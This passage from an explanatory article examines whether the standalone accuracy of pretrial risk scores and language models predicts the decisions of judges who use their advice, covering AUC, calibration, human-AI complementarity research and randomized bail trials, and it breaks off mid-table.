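# Does a model's accuracy when tested alone predict the decisions of judges who use its advice?

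## What does it mean to test a model alone, and to test it with a judge?

Many courts in the United States give judges a risk score, a calculated estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. More recently, some judges have also started using language models, AI systems that produce text and so can offer reasons, summaries and drafts as well as a conclusion. Posner and Saran (2026) note in *Judge AI* that judges and arbitrators already use off-the-shelf models of this kind. With both tools, the judge still makes the decision and may follow, adapt or ignore the tool's advice.

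Researchers usually test these models without a judge. They compare the model's answers with what later happened, with what the law requires or with what judges decided. The model's standalone accuracy is how often it is right. When a court adopts the model, its judges make assisted decisions, meaning decisions made after seeing the model's advice. How well standalone accuracy predicts assisted decisions is an empirical question, and the answer determines how much weight a court should give an impressive test result.

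### Bail and sentencing

For *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) observed first bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a court commissioner does the judge's work at this stage. Each hearing took three to seven minutes, and an afternoon's session covered 20 to 40 people. The commissioner reread the charges and the police affidavit on a computer. A prosecutor spoke about the charges, the criminal record and the facts of the arrest. A public defender responded with anything favourable, often a local address, family nearby or a job. The defendant usually said nothing to the court.

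The commissioner chose mainly between two kinds of bond. With a signature bond, the defendant pays nothing up front but owes a set sum if they miss court or break a condition of release, though the county rarely collected it. With a cash bond, the defendant must deposit the money first and stays in jail if they can't raise it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes four Utah counties where the judge saw even less than the commissioner did, making the first release decision from a file without a hearing.

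At sentencing, which follows conviction, the prosecution and the defence argue over the punishment and the judge decides it. The risk that the offender will commit another crime matters here too, but *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, points out that sentencing judges ordinarily also consider retribution and deterrence. Even a perfect forecast of reoffending would therefore not determine what punishment the crime deserves.

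### From nine factors to a recommendation

Much of the field evidence concerns one pretrial instrument, the Public Safety Assessment or PSA. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid researchers to build it, and dozens of US jurisdictions now give it to judges. According to APPR, an initiative that helps jurisdictions adopt the tool, the researchers started from 1.5 million cases and could use about half. In the others the person had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete. (Nobody can observe whether a jailed person would have missed court, a difficulty known as selective labels.)

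APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors: age, a violent current offence, a charge already pending, earlier convictions for misdemeanours, for felonies and for violent offences (three separate factors), a missed court date in the past two years, an older missed court date, and an earlier sentence to incarceration. Race and gender are not on the list. The PSA uses different subsets of the nine to predict three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence.

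*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) lists the points for every factor. For example, a 30-year-old arrested for a non-violent offence might have the record below.

| On the record | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | 0 |
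| Total points | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Result | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | No violence flag (needs 4 points) |

A local rule then turns the scores into a recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues give a simplified version of the rule in Dane County at the time of a randomized trial there. It recommended a signature bond if both scores were below 5 and cash bail otherwise. It also recommended cash bail, regardless of the scores, if there was a violence flag, an extradition or one of several serious violent charges. For the defendant in the table, the rule recommends a signature bond. A second recent missed court date would raise the failure-to-appear points from 4 to 6 and the score from 4 to 5, changing the recommendation to cash bail.

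The judge receives a printout with the scores, the nine inputs, the past events behind them and the recommendation. The judge is free to follow the recommendation, which is called adhering to it, or to decide otherwise, which is called overriding it.

The step from score to recommendation deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. The scores work the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rule for turning them into recommendations, based on its resources and tolerance for risk. A county that set its threshold for cash bail at 4 would recommend it for the same defendant on the same prediction. Imai and colleagues stress a more basic problem, which is that a risk score estimates what would happen if the court released the person without intervening, not whether cash bail would change that. Some defendants with high scores may be just as likely to miss court after posting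 bail, so even a correct prediction about them doesn't support one decision over another.

### What counts as accurate

Accuracy, the share of predictions that come true, is a badly misleading measure when the event is rare. Suppose a court releases 1,000 defendants and the police arrest 50 of them again, a base rate of 5 per cent. A rule that predicts "no arrest" for everybody is right 950 times, so it is 95 per cent accurate, but it is useless because it treats every defendant the same. Now suppose a tool flags 100 people as high risk, and the police arrest 25 of them again. The tool has identified half of the 50 people who were rearrested. It has also made 75 false positives (people it flagged who were not rearrested) and 25 false negatives (people it rated low risk who were). Its accuracy is 90 per cent, lower than that of the rule.

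Base rates this low occur in practice. In the Dane County data of Ben-Michael and colleagues, 109 of 1,891 cases (5.8 per cent) led to a new violent arrest.

Once a judge acts on the prediction, the two kinds of error affect different people. In bail decisions, a false positive leads the judge to restrict someone who would have complied, while a false negative leads the judge to release someone who then misses court or is rearrested, possibly for a crime with a new victim. Lowering the threshold for "high risk" reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. This seems right, since data cannot determine how many unnecessary detentions are justified to prevent one crime.

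Researchers therefore prefer a measure that does not depend on a threshold, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not, with ties counting as half. A coin flip gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. The rule that predicts "no arrest" for everybody also gets 0.5, because every pair is a tie. The tool with 100 flags gets about 0.71, because it ranks 46 per cent of pairs correctly and 4 per cent wrongly, and the other 50 per cent are ties.

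That imaginary tool is about as good as the real ones. Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the range of AUC values in that review as 0.64 to 0.73, and report a range of 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing tools in the larger studies. Desmarais and colleagues describe the typical pretrial result as good to excellent, which is fair by the conventions of the field, but three out of four flags can be wrong even when the AUC is 0.71.

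The AUC measures how well a tool ranks people by risk, but not its calibration, which is whether the probabilities themselves are right. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10 per cent of the people it gives a 10 per cent risk will go on to reoffend. Doubling all of that tool's probabilities would leave its AUC unchanged but overstate everyone's risk. Calibration arguably matters more than ranking for a judge who uses the number to decide whether the risk is high enough to justify jail, yet Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report it.

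### Three questions that need separate answers

All of these measures describe the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that debates about courtroom AI tend to run together:

- Does the tool predict the outcome?
- Does it predict better than an unaided judge?
- Does a judge decide better with the tool than without it?

They argue that the tool and the judge have different information. The tool uses recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge has those facts too, and also sees things no database holds, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. But the judge is also exposed to noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner, which may seem informative but predict nothing. A tool with a respectable AUC can therefore predict worse than judges, if what they see in the courtroom improves their predictions more than the noise worsens them. It can also predict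 better. We can't tell which from the tool's AUC alone, because it doesn't measure the judges' predictions.

A tool that predicts more accurately than a judge does not necessarily improve the judge's decisions. The benefit of advice is the difference between the decisions judges make with the tool and those they would make without it, and a standalone test measures neither. Judges may disregard the tool. In the Utah data of Imai and colleagues, judges who were given the PSA set cash bail despite a recommendation to release in 46.1 per cent of all cases. Judges may also follow the tool mainly where they already agreed with it, in which case its accuracy makes little difference. Conversely, a tool that is less accurate than judges overall could still improve their decisions if it were right where they tend to go wrong and they could tell when to follow it.

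A full evaluation therefore compares three ways of deciding, which Imai and colleagues call human-alone, human-with-AI and AI-alone. AI-alone means applying the recommendation automatically, and it is the only one a standalone test covers. Comparing the model with a judge adds human-alone. Neither test covers human-with-AI, the arrangement courts actually adopt.

### Testing a language model alone

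Tests of language models on legal decisions have mostly been contests between models and judges. For example, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reused an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had run with 61 US federal judges. In the case, a driver injures his passenger, the court values her pain and suffering at $750,000, and the judge must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs the damages. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap.

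The experimenters varied three things. They placed the judge either in Wyoming, where a firm rule applies the law of the state where the accident happened, or in South Dakota, where a looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took that to mean the state where both parties lived. They also swapped the state of the accident with the state where the parties lived, and made either the driver or the passenger more sympathetic. Each of the eight resulting versions had a legally correct answer. Posner and Saran gave the same materials to GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, 25 times per version.

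GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs. The judges gave it in 32 of 61 cases, or 52 per cent.

The size of that gap depends heavily on South Dakota. Under Wyoming's rule, 10 of 13 judges followed the law, compared with 22 of 48 under South Dakota's standard. So 26 of the 29 departures come from the setting where the correct answer is least certain. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard permits only one outcome, and they concede that the true gap may be smaller than it looks. But 14 of those 26 decisions contain an ordinary mistake that discretion does not excuse. The judge treated the parties as living in different states because the driver had moved after the accident, when what matters legally is where they lived at the time of the accident.

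The comparison has other limits. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to consult. Running one model 200 times is more like asking one person 200 times than asking 200 judges. The result also depends heavily on the model. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, but GPT-4o scored 90 per cent and GPT-4.1 only 50 per cent. GPT-4.1 was right every time under the South Dakota standard and wrong every time under the Wyoming rule, so its average doesn't show that a judge applying the Wyoming rule would have received only wrong advice.

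Following the law more closely may not be the same as judging better. Posner and Saran raised this issue in their earlier paper, in which GPT-4o decided a war-crimes appeal first given to 31 federal judges. Both the model and law students followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was. The judges did not, but few people would conclude that the students were better judges.

Sentencing has no right answer, not even a contestable one, to score a model against. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study from the University of Haifa, compares GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced two fictional offenders, one for rape and one for violence. It uses the judges' average sentence as the benchmark. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did, and were closer to that average than the judges' own sentences were.

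A model that matches the judges' average sentence has a smaller squared error, on average, than a judge drawn at random, so this benchmark is less circular than it sounds. Suppose three judges impose four, six and eight years, and a model imposes six. If the right sentence is four years, the model's squared error is 4, while the judges' squared errors of 0, 4 and 16 average nearly 7. The model keeps this advantage whatever the right sentence is, because it removes the scatter between judges. But if the judges are too harsh on average, the model is too harsh as well, and the benchmark cannot measure that error.

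No judge received the model's advice in either study. Klerman and Spamann collected their judges' decisions in 2017 and 2018, years before GPT-5 existed, and the Haifa judges' sentences were used only for comparison. The effect of the advice would have depended on why a judge went wrong, which the 52 per cent figure does not show. A judge who had mistaken where the parties lived might have corrected the error after reading GPT-5's paragraph. But two of the judges in Wyoming already knew the rule and invoked a public policy exception to avoid the Kansas cap, so an accurate statement of the rule would have told them nothing new.

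## Why can an accurate tool fail to improve decisions?

The value of advice from a language model or a risk score depends on how often the advice is right and on how judges use it when it is right and when it is wrong.

### The arithmetic

Call a tool's standalone accuracy *a*. When its advice is right, the judge's final decision is right with probability *p*. When its advice is wrong, the final decision is still right with probability *q*, because judges catch some errors. Every case belongs to one group or the other, so:

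assisted accuracy = a·p + (1 − a)·q

A standalone test measures only *a*.

To find out whether the advice helped, we also need to know how the same judge would have done unaided on the same cases. Let p₀ be the judge's unaided accuracy where the tool is right, and q₀ the judge's unaided accuracy where the tool is wrong. Unaided accuracy overall is then a·p₀ + (1 − a)·q₀. Subtracting this from assisted accuracy shows that advice helps only if:

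a(p − p₀) > (1 − a)(q₀ − q)

The left side is what the judge gains from right advice, and the right side is what the judge loses to wrong advice.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, express the same quantity as the sum of correct adherence and correct overrides. If there are only two possible decisions, *p* is how often the judge adheres to right advice and *q* is how often the judge overrides wrong advice. In their example, a tool is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person follows it in 7 of the 10. The person's final accuracy could be 100, 80, 60 or 40 per cent, depending on which three recommendations they override. The tool's accuracy and the person's adherence rate together therefore don't determine the person's final accuracy.

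A more accurate tool can also produce worse decisions. The example below uses invented numbers. Without the tool, the judge is right 80 per cent of the time, both on cases the tool gets right and on cases it gets wrong.

| Invented example | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (a) | 80% | 90% |
| Judge is right when the advice is right (p) | 90% | 92% |
| Judge is right when the advice is wrong (q) | 60% | 5% |
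| Gain from right advice, per 1,000 cases | 80 | 108 |
| Loss from wrong advice, per 1,000 cases | 40 | 75 |
| Assisted accuracy | 84.0% | 83.3% |

Tool A is wrong in 200 cases out of 1,000, and the judge catches 120 of those errors, leaving 80. Tool B is wrong in only 100 cases, but the judge trusts it more and catches just 5 of its errors, leaving 95.

This example depends on judges checking Tool B's advice far less than Tool A's. If they caught more than 12 per cent of Tool B's errors, it would lead to better decisions than Tool A. They also follow its wrong advice slightly more often than its right advice (95 per cent against 92), which is plausible only if its remaining errors are unusually convincing. But when two tools are closer in accuracy, a much smaller change in behaviour can cancel the better tool's advantage. Suppose a third tool is right 82 per cent of the time and *p* stays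 at 90 per cent. Its advantage over Tool A disappears if judges catch 56 per cent of its errors instead of 60. Real choices between two risk scores are probably closer to this case, because their AUC values are so similar.

There is some evidence that people adjust this way. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments by Dunning and colleagues in which people quickly came to over-rely on highly accurate automation and under-relied on less accurate automation. A fall in *q* is also the main worry in research on automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking.

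Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They assumed that a user accepts a recommendation when the tool is confident and otherwise solves the problem personally, which takes effort. The tool's accuracy then matters only in the cases the user accepts, so a developer might do well to sacrifice accuracy in the others. The logic is sound, but their results on recidivism data are unimpressive. Training a simple model for teamwork cut its accuracy from 67 to 50 per cent. The team's expected payoff rose from 0.485 to 0.5, but its realised payoff fell from 0.52 to 0.5. Under their assumptions, a user who ignores the tool and solves every case also gets 0.5, which suggests that nobody would use the retrained model.

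Medical studies provide data for every term of the identity. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts for 12 radiologists reading knee scans and 21 endoscopists judging bowel lesions on video.

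| | Knee scans | Bowel lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (a) | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| Final answer right when advice right (p) | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| Unaided answer right on those cases (p₀) | 77.1% | 86.0% |
| Final answer right when advice wrong (q) | 66.3% | 41.8% |
| Unaided answer right on those cases (q₀) | 72.9% | 52.1% |
| Unaided accuracy overall | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| Assisted accuracy overall | 77.3% | 80.2% |

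The endoscopists and radiologists were about equally accurate unaided. The endoscopists' tool was less accurate than they were, yet it raised their accuracy by more than 3 points. The radiologists' tool was more accurate than they were but raised their accuracy by only 1 point. The gains differed mostly because the groups responded differently to correct advice. When the tool was right and they were wrong, radiologists switched to its answer in 46 of 284 cases, and endoscopists in 827 of 1,078. A more accurate tool would have done little for radiologists who ignored its advice. The tasks differed and the radiologists' AI was only simulated, so these results don't show that weaker tools are better.

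### What changes p and q

Correct advice can improve a judge's decision only when the judge would otherwise be wrong, so the possible gain depends on whether the judge and the tool err on the same cases. Suppose each is right 80 per cent of the time and the judge always chooses one of their two answers. If both are wrong on the same 20 per cent of cases, the tool can never correct the judge, and the final decisions can be right at most 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 4 per cent of cases, so the maximum is 96 per cent. If they are never wrong on the same case, the maximum is 100 per cent.

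People and AI models can be more accurate together when they make different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because their errors tended to cancel out. However, a judge has to decide in a particular case whether to defer to one opinion, which is harder than pooling many.

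Judges can also double-count evidence that they share with a tool. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a person who treats a tool's evidence as new when they already have much of it. For example, a person might be right 76 per cent of the time alone and use a tool that is right 65 per cent of the time, with nine-tenths of its evidence already known to them. If they give the tool's evidence full weight, their assisted accuracy is about 75 per cent under the paper's formula. A tool with no information would have left it at 76, so over this range the more capable tool does more harm. A fully rational user would allow for the overlap and never do worse than either source alone.

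A judge in a bail hearing seems likely to make this mistake, because the judge has just heard most of the facts that go into the PSA. A judge who has already counted a missed court date against the defendant may count it again on seeing a high score. The tool can still help if the judge weighs those facts badly. The loss in the example is also small, at about one point, and Kong and colleagues' data are a poor test of double counting because, by their estimate, only 7 to 13 per cent of the AI's evidence overlapped with the users'.

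The accuracy of decisions also depends on whether the judge can tell good advice from bad. A judge who can't will follow right and wrong advice equally often. Schoeffer and colleagues show that, with two options, such a judge's expected accuracy can't exceed the tool's, so discretion can improve accuracy only if the judge uses it selectively. If the tool is right 70 per cent of the time and the judge follows it at random 70 per cent of the time, the judge's expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent. Following the tool every time would raise it to 70 per cent.

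Researchers can look for this ability by separating the cases where the model is right from those where it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports this split for 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly. On those it had answered incorrectly, accuracy changed by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The benefit therefore came mainly through *p*, with no clear improvement in people's ability to overcome the model's errors.

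Better presentation might help with *q*. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built a language model tool that checks whether debt cases meet the legal requirements for judgment against a defendant who has not responded. The tool links each recommendation to passages in the case file so that the reviewer can check it. In an experiment with 66 law students, assisted reviewers were 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 per cent faster. The gains were largest where reviewers had to search many documents. This solution can't be applied directly to a risk score, because a prediction about next month is much harder to check than a quotation from a file.

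Judges may also know things the model doesn't. Psychologists call the clearest examples "broken leg" cases, after an illustration by Paul Meehl. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Similarly, a bail judge might learn that a defendant missed court because he was in hospital. Such information raises q₀, and it keeps *q* high as long as the judge still acts on it after seeing the score. It doesn't help if the judge treats too many cases as exceptions, because *p* then falls too.

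Some apparent errors are disagreements about goals. The identity applies only when "right" means the same thing for the tool and the judge. If a tool predicts that an offender won't be rearrested and the judge still imposes a long sentence as retribution, a researcher who scores the sentence against rearrest will count it as a wrong override. Better predictions wouldn't change that judge's decision, because the sentence wasn't based on the risk of rearrest.

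The identity also gives false positives and false negatives the same weight. An analyst can avoid this by calculating *a*, *p* and *q* separately for defendants who would comply if released and for those who would not, and then deciding how much each kind of error matters.

### Do people and models do better together?

Complementarity means that a person and a model together decide better than either does alone. In the invented example, the judge and Tool A achieve this, scoring 80 per cent each alone and 84 per cent together. With Tool B's advice, the judge scores 83.3 per cent, which is better than the judge alone but falls short of complementarity because the tool alone would score 90 per cent.

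Complementarity is uncommon. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, which measures a difference in performance relative to the usual spread in scores.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against the better of human or AI alone | −0.23 |
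| Combination against humans alone | +0.64 |
| Against the better alone, decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Against the better alone, creation tasks | +0.19 |
| Against the better alone, when the human was stronger | +0.46 |
| Against the better alone, when the AI was stronger | −0.54 |

So people usually performed better with AI than without it, but when the AI was better than the people, the combination usually performed worse than the AI alone. The loss was clear in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, as a judge does when choosing between a signature bond and cash bail. The gain in creation tasks, such as writing, was based on only 34 results and was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it differed significantly from the loss in decision tasks.

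Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that held the AI's accuracy constant across two tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People's accuracy rose from 55 per cent alone to 69 per cent with the AI on the reviews, and from 81 per cent to 90 per cent on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This seems plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate that explanation.

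For a court, the comparison with the better of the two is arguably the wrong one. If the law requires a judge to decide, it doesn't matter much that the tool would have done better alone, and the relevant average is the encouraging +0.64. But the results behind that average vary widely, and the participants included students and online workers as well as doctors, so it would be unwise to assume that judges benefit as much. In the Dane County trial, the judge went against slightly more than 30 per cent of the recommendations, and Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that providing the recommendations did not improve accuracy.

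Newer models have not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, with 1,955 results in total. Humans working with AI again did better than humans alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison, because most researchers never tested the AI alone on the same task. Gains over unaided humans were larger when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations. The newer analysis did not correct for the number of such comparisons, so the finding about explanations is tentative.

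Theory helps explain why it is hard for a person and a model together to do better than either would alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for turning two parties' calibrated probabilities into a decision will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it almost always defers to the same one. It is safer for one party to step in only when the other has made an obvious error.

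A person and an AI show complementarity when they are more accurate together than either is alone. Campagner and colleagues give an exact condition for this in the common case where people keep an answer that the AI agrees with. The AI must be wrong more often than right when the person overrides it, and the person's own answer must be wrong more often than right when the person gives way. Three of the seven clinical studies showed complementarity. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians' overrides were wrong more often than right.

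Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it, but the clinicians in those four studies were mostly too stubborn rather than too deferential. By the paper's counts, they kept a wrong answer despite right advice 1,339 times and abandoned a right answer for wrong advice only 169 times. The studies' design may have contributed, since people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. A judge who receives a risk score with the case file has not yet committed to an answer.

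### When a more accurate tool does lead to better decisions

Standalone accuracy still matters. The identity can also be written as q + a(p − q). If *p* is greater than *q* and both stay the same when a court switches to a more accurate tool, the court's decisions must become more accurate.

Two assumptions are enough to keep *p* and *q* the same when there are two options and the judge keeps any answer the tool agrees with:

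- **Independent errors:** the judge's unaided accuracy is the same, *h*, whether the tool is right or wrong, and this holds for both tools.
- **Stable adherence:** when the judge and the tool disagree, the judge gives way with the same probability, *s*, whoever is right and whichever tool it is.

Then p = h + (1 − h)s and q = h(1 − s), and the identity reduces to:

assisted accuracy = (1 − s)h + s·a

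The accuracy of the final decisions is a weighted average of the judge's accuracy and the tool's. If the judge is right 80 per cent of the time and gives way in half of all disagreements, a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time raises accuracy to 85 per cent. In this example, each extra point of the tool's standalone accuracy adds half a point to the accuracy of the final decisions. Advice helps whenever the tool is more accurate than the judge and the judge sometimes gives way.

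But an average can't be higher than both of the numbers that go into it, so these assumptions rule out complementarity. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) contains a more general proof that giving advice a constant weight can never achieve complementarity. A judge can achieve it by giving way more readily to right advice than to wrong advice. Even then, the more accurate of two tools leads to better decisions, provided that the judge gives way to right advice at the same rate with both tools, and to wrong advice at the same rate with both.

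The best evidence for the optimistic view comes from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), an experiment in which online workers answered 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Kong and colleagues reanalysed the cases in which workers first answered alone and the model then gave a definite answer. In these cases, workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for those with Llama. Workers used the two models' answers in nearly the same way, so the better model led to better decisions, as the formula predicts.

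The standalone test was much worse at predicting the size of the difference. Across the full set of questions, GPT-4o's lead over Llama was 25 percentage points when Chang and colleagues tested the models alone. It shrank to 9 points when people used the models straight away and to 5 when they tried to answer by themselves first. A model's accuracy on a particular question was also a weak predictor of how accurately people answered it with the model's help. The correlation was about 0.45, whereas Chang and colleagues would have expected at least 0.88 if assisted and standalone accuracy had been the same thing.

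Part of the reason is that *a* in the identity is the accuracy of the advice a person actually receives, which can differ from the model's accuracy in a standalone test. The test gives the model the complete question, whereas the workers wrote their own prompts and sometimes left things out. For a risk score, *a* should be close to the test result if staff enter the data correctly, but for a language model it also depends on what the judge asks.

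The experiment's conditions also made stable adherence unusually likely. The workers used an unnamed "AI Chatbot", so they had no reputation to go on, and each used it for only nine questions. Judges would know which tool they had, and probably how well it had done in tests. If that makes them check its advice less, publishing an impressive standalone result could lower *q* and weaken the relationship that made the result useful.

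## How can the effect of advice on judges be measured?

The clinicians in the knee-scan and bowel-lesion studies answered twice, before and after seeing the AI's answer, and researchers knew the correct diagnosis in every case. A bail judge normally decides a case once, with or without the risk score, and the right decision may never become known. To find out whether advice improves judges' decisions, researchers have to compare different groups of cases without knowing the right decision in many of them.

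### Two obstacles

A judge's errors are hard to count because court records show only how released defendants behaved, a problem called selective labels. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases, releases 700 defendants and sets cash bail for the other 300. Of the 700, 560 comply and 140 fail, meaning they miss court or the police arrest them again. The 140 failures are false negatives. The false positives are the people among the 300 who would have complied if the judge had released them, but court records don't show how many there were. The judge has therefore made between 140 and 440 errors.

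Cash bail complicates this more than outright detention does. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that defendants who pay cash bail go free with money at stake, so even their behaviour doesn't show what they would have done without it. In the examples below, "released" means released without cash bail, and "restricted" means given cash bail.

Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) warns that every method of doing so depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains that it can be misleading to assume restricted defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, because judges also act on facts that the data don't contain. If a judge restricts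 one of two men with identical records because he has threatened to leave the state, the other man's good behaviour is weak evidence of how the first would have behaved. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another approach, which is to infer the missing outcome where several decision-makers consistently reject the same kind of case. In bail, that would mean assuming that judges are right whenever they agree, which is part of what a study of judges' decisions is meant to test.

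Researchers who make no assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved if released may learn almost nothing. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where 83 per cent of defendants were released before trial, so outcomes were missing for only 17 per cent. They assumed first that all the detained defendants would have complied, then that none would have, and found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

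The other obstacle, the omitted payoff problem, is that a judge may be pursuing an aim that the evaluation leaves out. Even the lawful aims of bail differ between states. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) cites a New York statute that focuses only on the risk that a defendant will miss court, while other states tell judges to consider the risk of new crimes as well. A researcher who scored New York decisions against rearrests would count some lawful decisions as mistakes.

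The problem is worse at sentencing, where judges may lawfully pursue several aims at once. That is one reason Angelova and colleagues studied bail, where the law in the city they studied allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Because some judges might still care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, the researchers repeated their analysis with each type of misconduct separately, and again with each offence weighted by its cost to society. The results were similar, which is reassuring, but these checks cover only aims that can be measured in the data. For example, a judge who detains a man to calm a frightened witness may achieve that aim even if the man would never have been arrested if released.

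Randomization helps a lot with the selective labels problem, but it does not solve the omitted payoff problem. It can show that advice changed a judge's decisions, but someone still has to decide which changes are improvements.

### Randomizing cases

The most direct design is to choose at random which cases come with advice. In Dane County, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated PSA scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. Only the clerk knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group.

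This gives a fair comparison between humans deciding alone and humans deciding with AI. The effect on decisions is the difference between the two groups, or arms. The effect on errors is harder to calculate because false positives can't be observed in either arm, but Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the *change* in false positives can be calculated from data on the people the judge released.

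Every defendant who would comply if released is either released, in which case we see them comply, or restricted, in which case they are a false positive. So in each arm:

would-be compliers = released and complied + false positives

Random assignment gives both arms the same share of would-be compliers, apart from chance. If one term on the right goes up, the other must go down by the same amount:

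change in false positives = −(change in released and complied)

The judge in the earlier example now receives advice on another 1,000 randomly chosen cases and releases 720 people, of whom 150 fail. Let F be the unknown number of false positives without advice.

| Per 1,000 cases | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and failed (false negatives) | 140 | 150 | +10 |
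| Released and complied | 560 | 570 | +10 |
| Restricted, would have complied (false positives) | F | F − 10 | −10 |
| Restricted, would have failed | 300 − F | 290 − F | −10 |
| Total errors | 140 + F | 140 + F | 0 |

False negatives rise by 10 and false positives fall by 10, so total errors stay the same. We still don't know how many errors the judge makes, because F could be almost anything up to 290, but F cancels out of the comparison. Without random assignment, the same figures would be compatible with anything from 290 fewer errors to 290 more.

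Whether the advice helped depends on the weight given to each error. The advice added 10 false negatives and removed 10 false positives, so it did harm if restricting someone unnecessarily is half as bad as releasing someone who fails, and helped if it is twice as bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the range of weights for which the data favour the judge with advice, the range for which they favour the judge without it, and the range in between where they are inconclusive.

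The zero in the table would also be an imprecise estimate in a trial with 1,000 cases per arm, which is about the size of the interim Dane County data. Its 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 64 errors in each direction, before any adjustment for the characteristics of the cases. Such a trial could easily fail to detect the effect of advice that prevented 30 errors per 1,000 cases.

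The derivation also assumes that the printout affects defendants' behaviour only through the decision the researchers record. That assumption fails if a judge tells a defendant about the score and the defendant behaves differently because of it. It can also fail if the printout changes conditions of release such as monitoring or drug testing, which Dane County judges can add and both research teams left out of their analysis. Suppose the printout leads the judge to release the same 700 people but monitor more of them, and 10 more comply because of the monitoring. The formula would then give 10 fewer false positives, even though the judge released no additional people.

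### Why the tool alone can only be bounded

A trial of this kind has no arm in which the AI decides alone, because the court never applies the recommendations automatically. Researchers know what the tool recommended in every case, but not always what would have happened if the judge had followed the recommendation. The table below splits the 1,000 unadvised cases by the recommendation that staff withheld from the judge.

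| Judge's decision without advice | Tool recommends release (750) | Tool recommends cash bail (250) |
|---|---|---|
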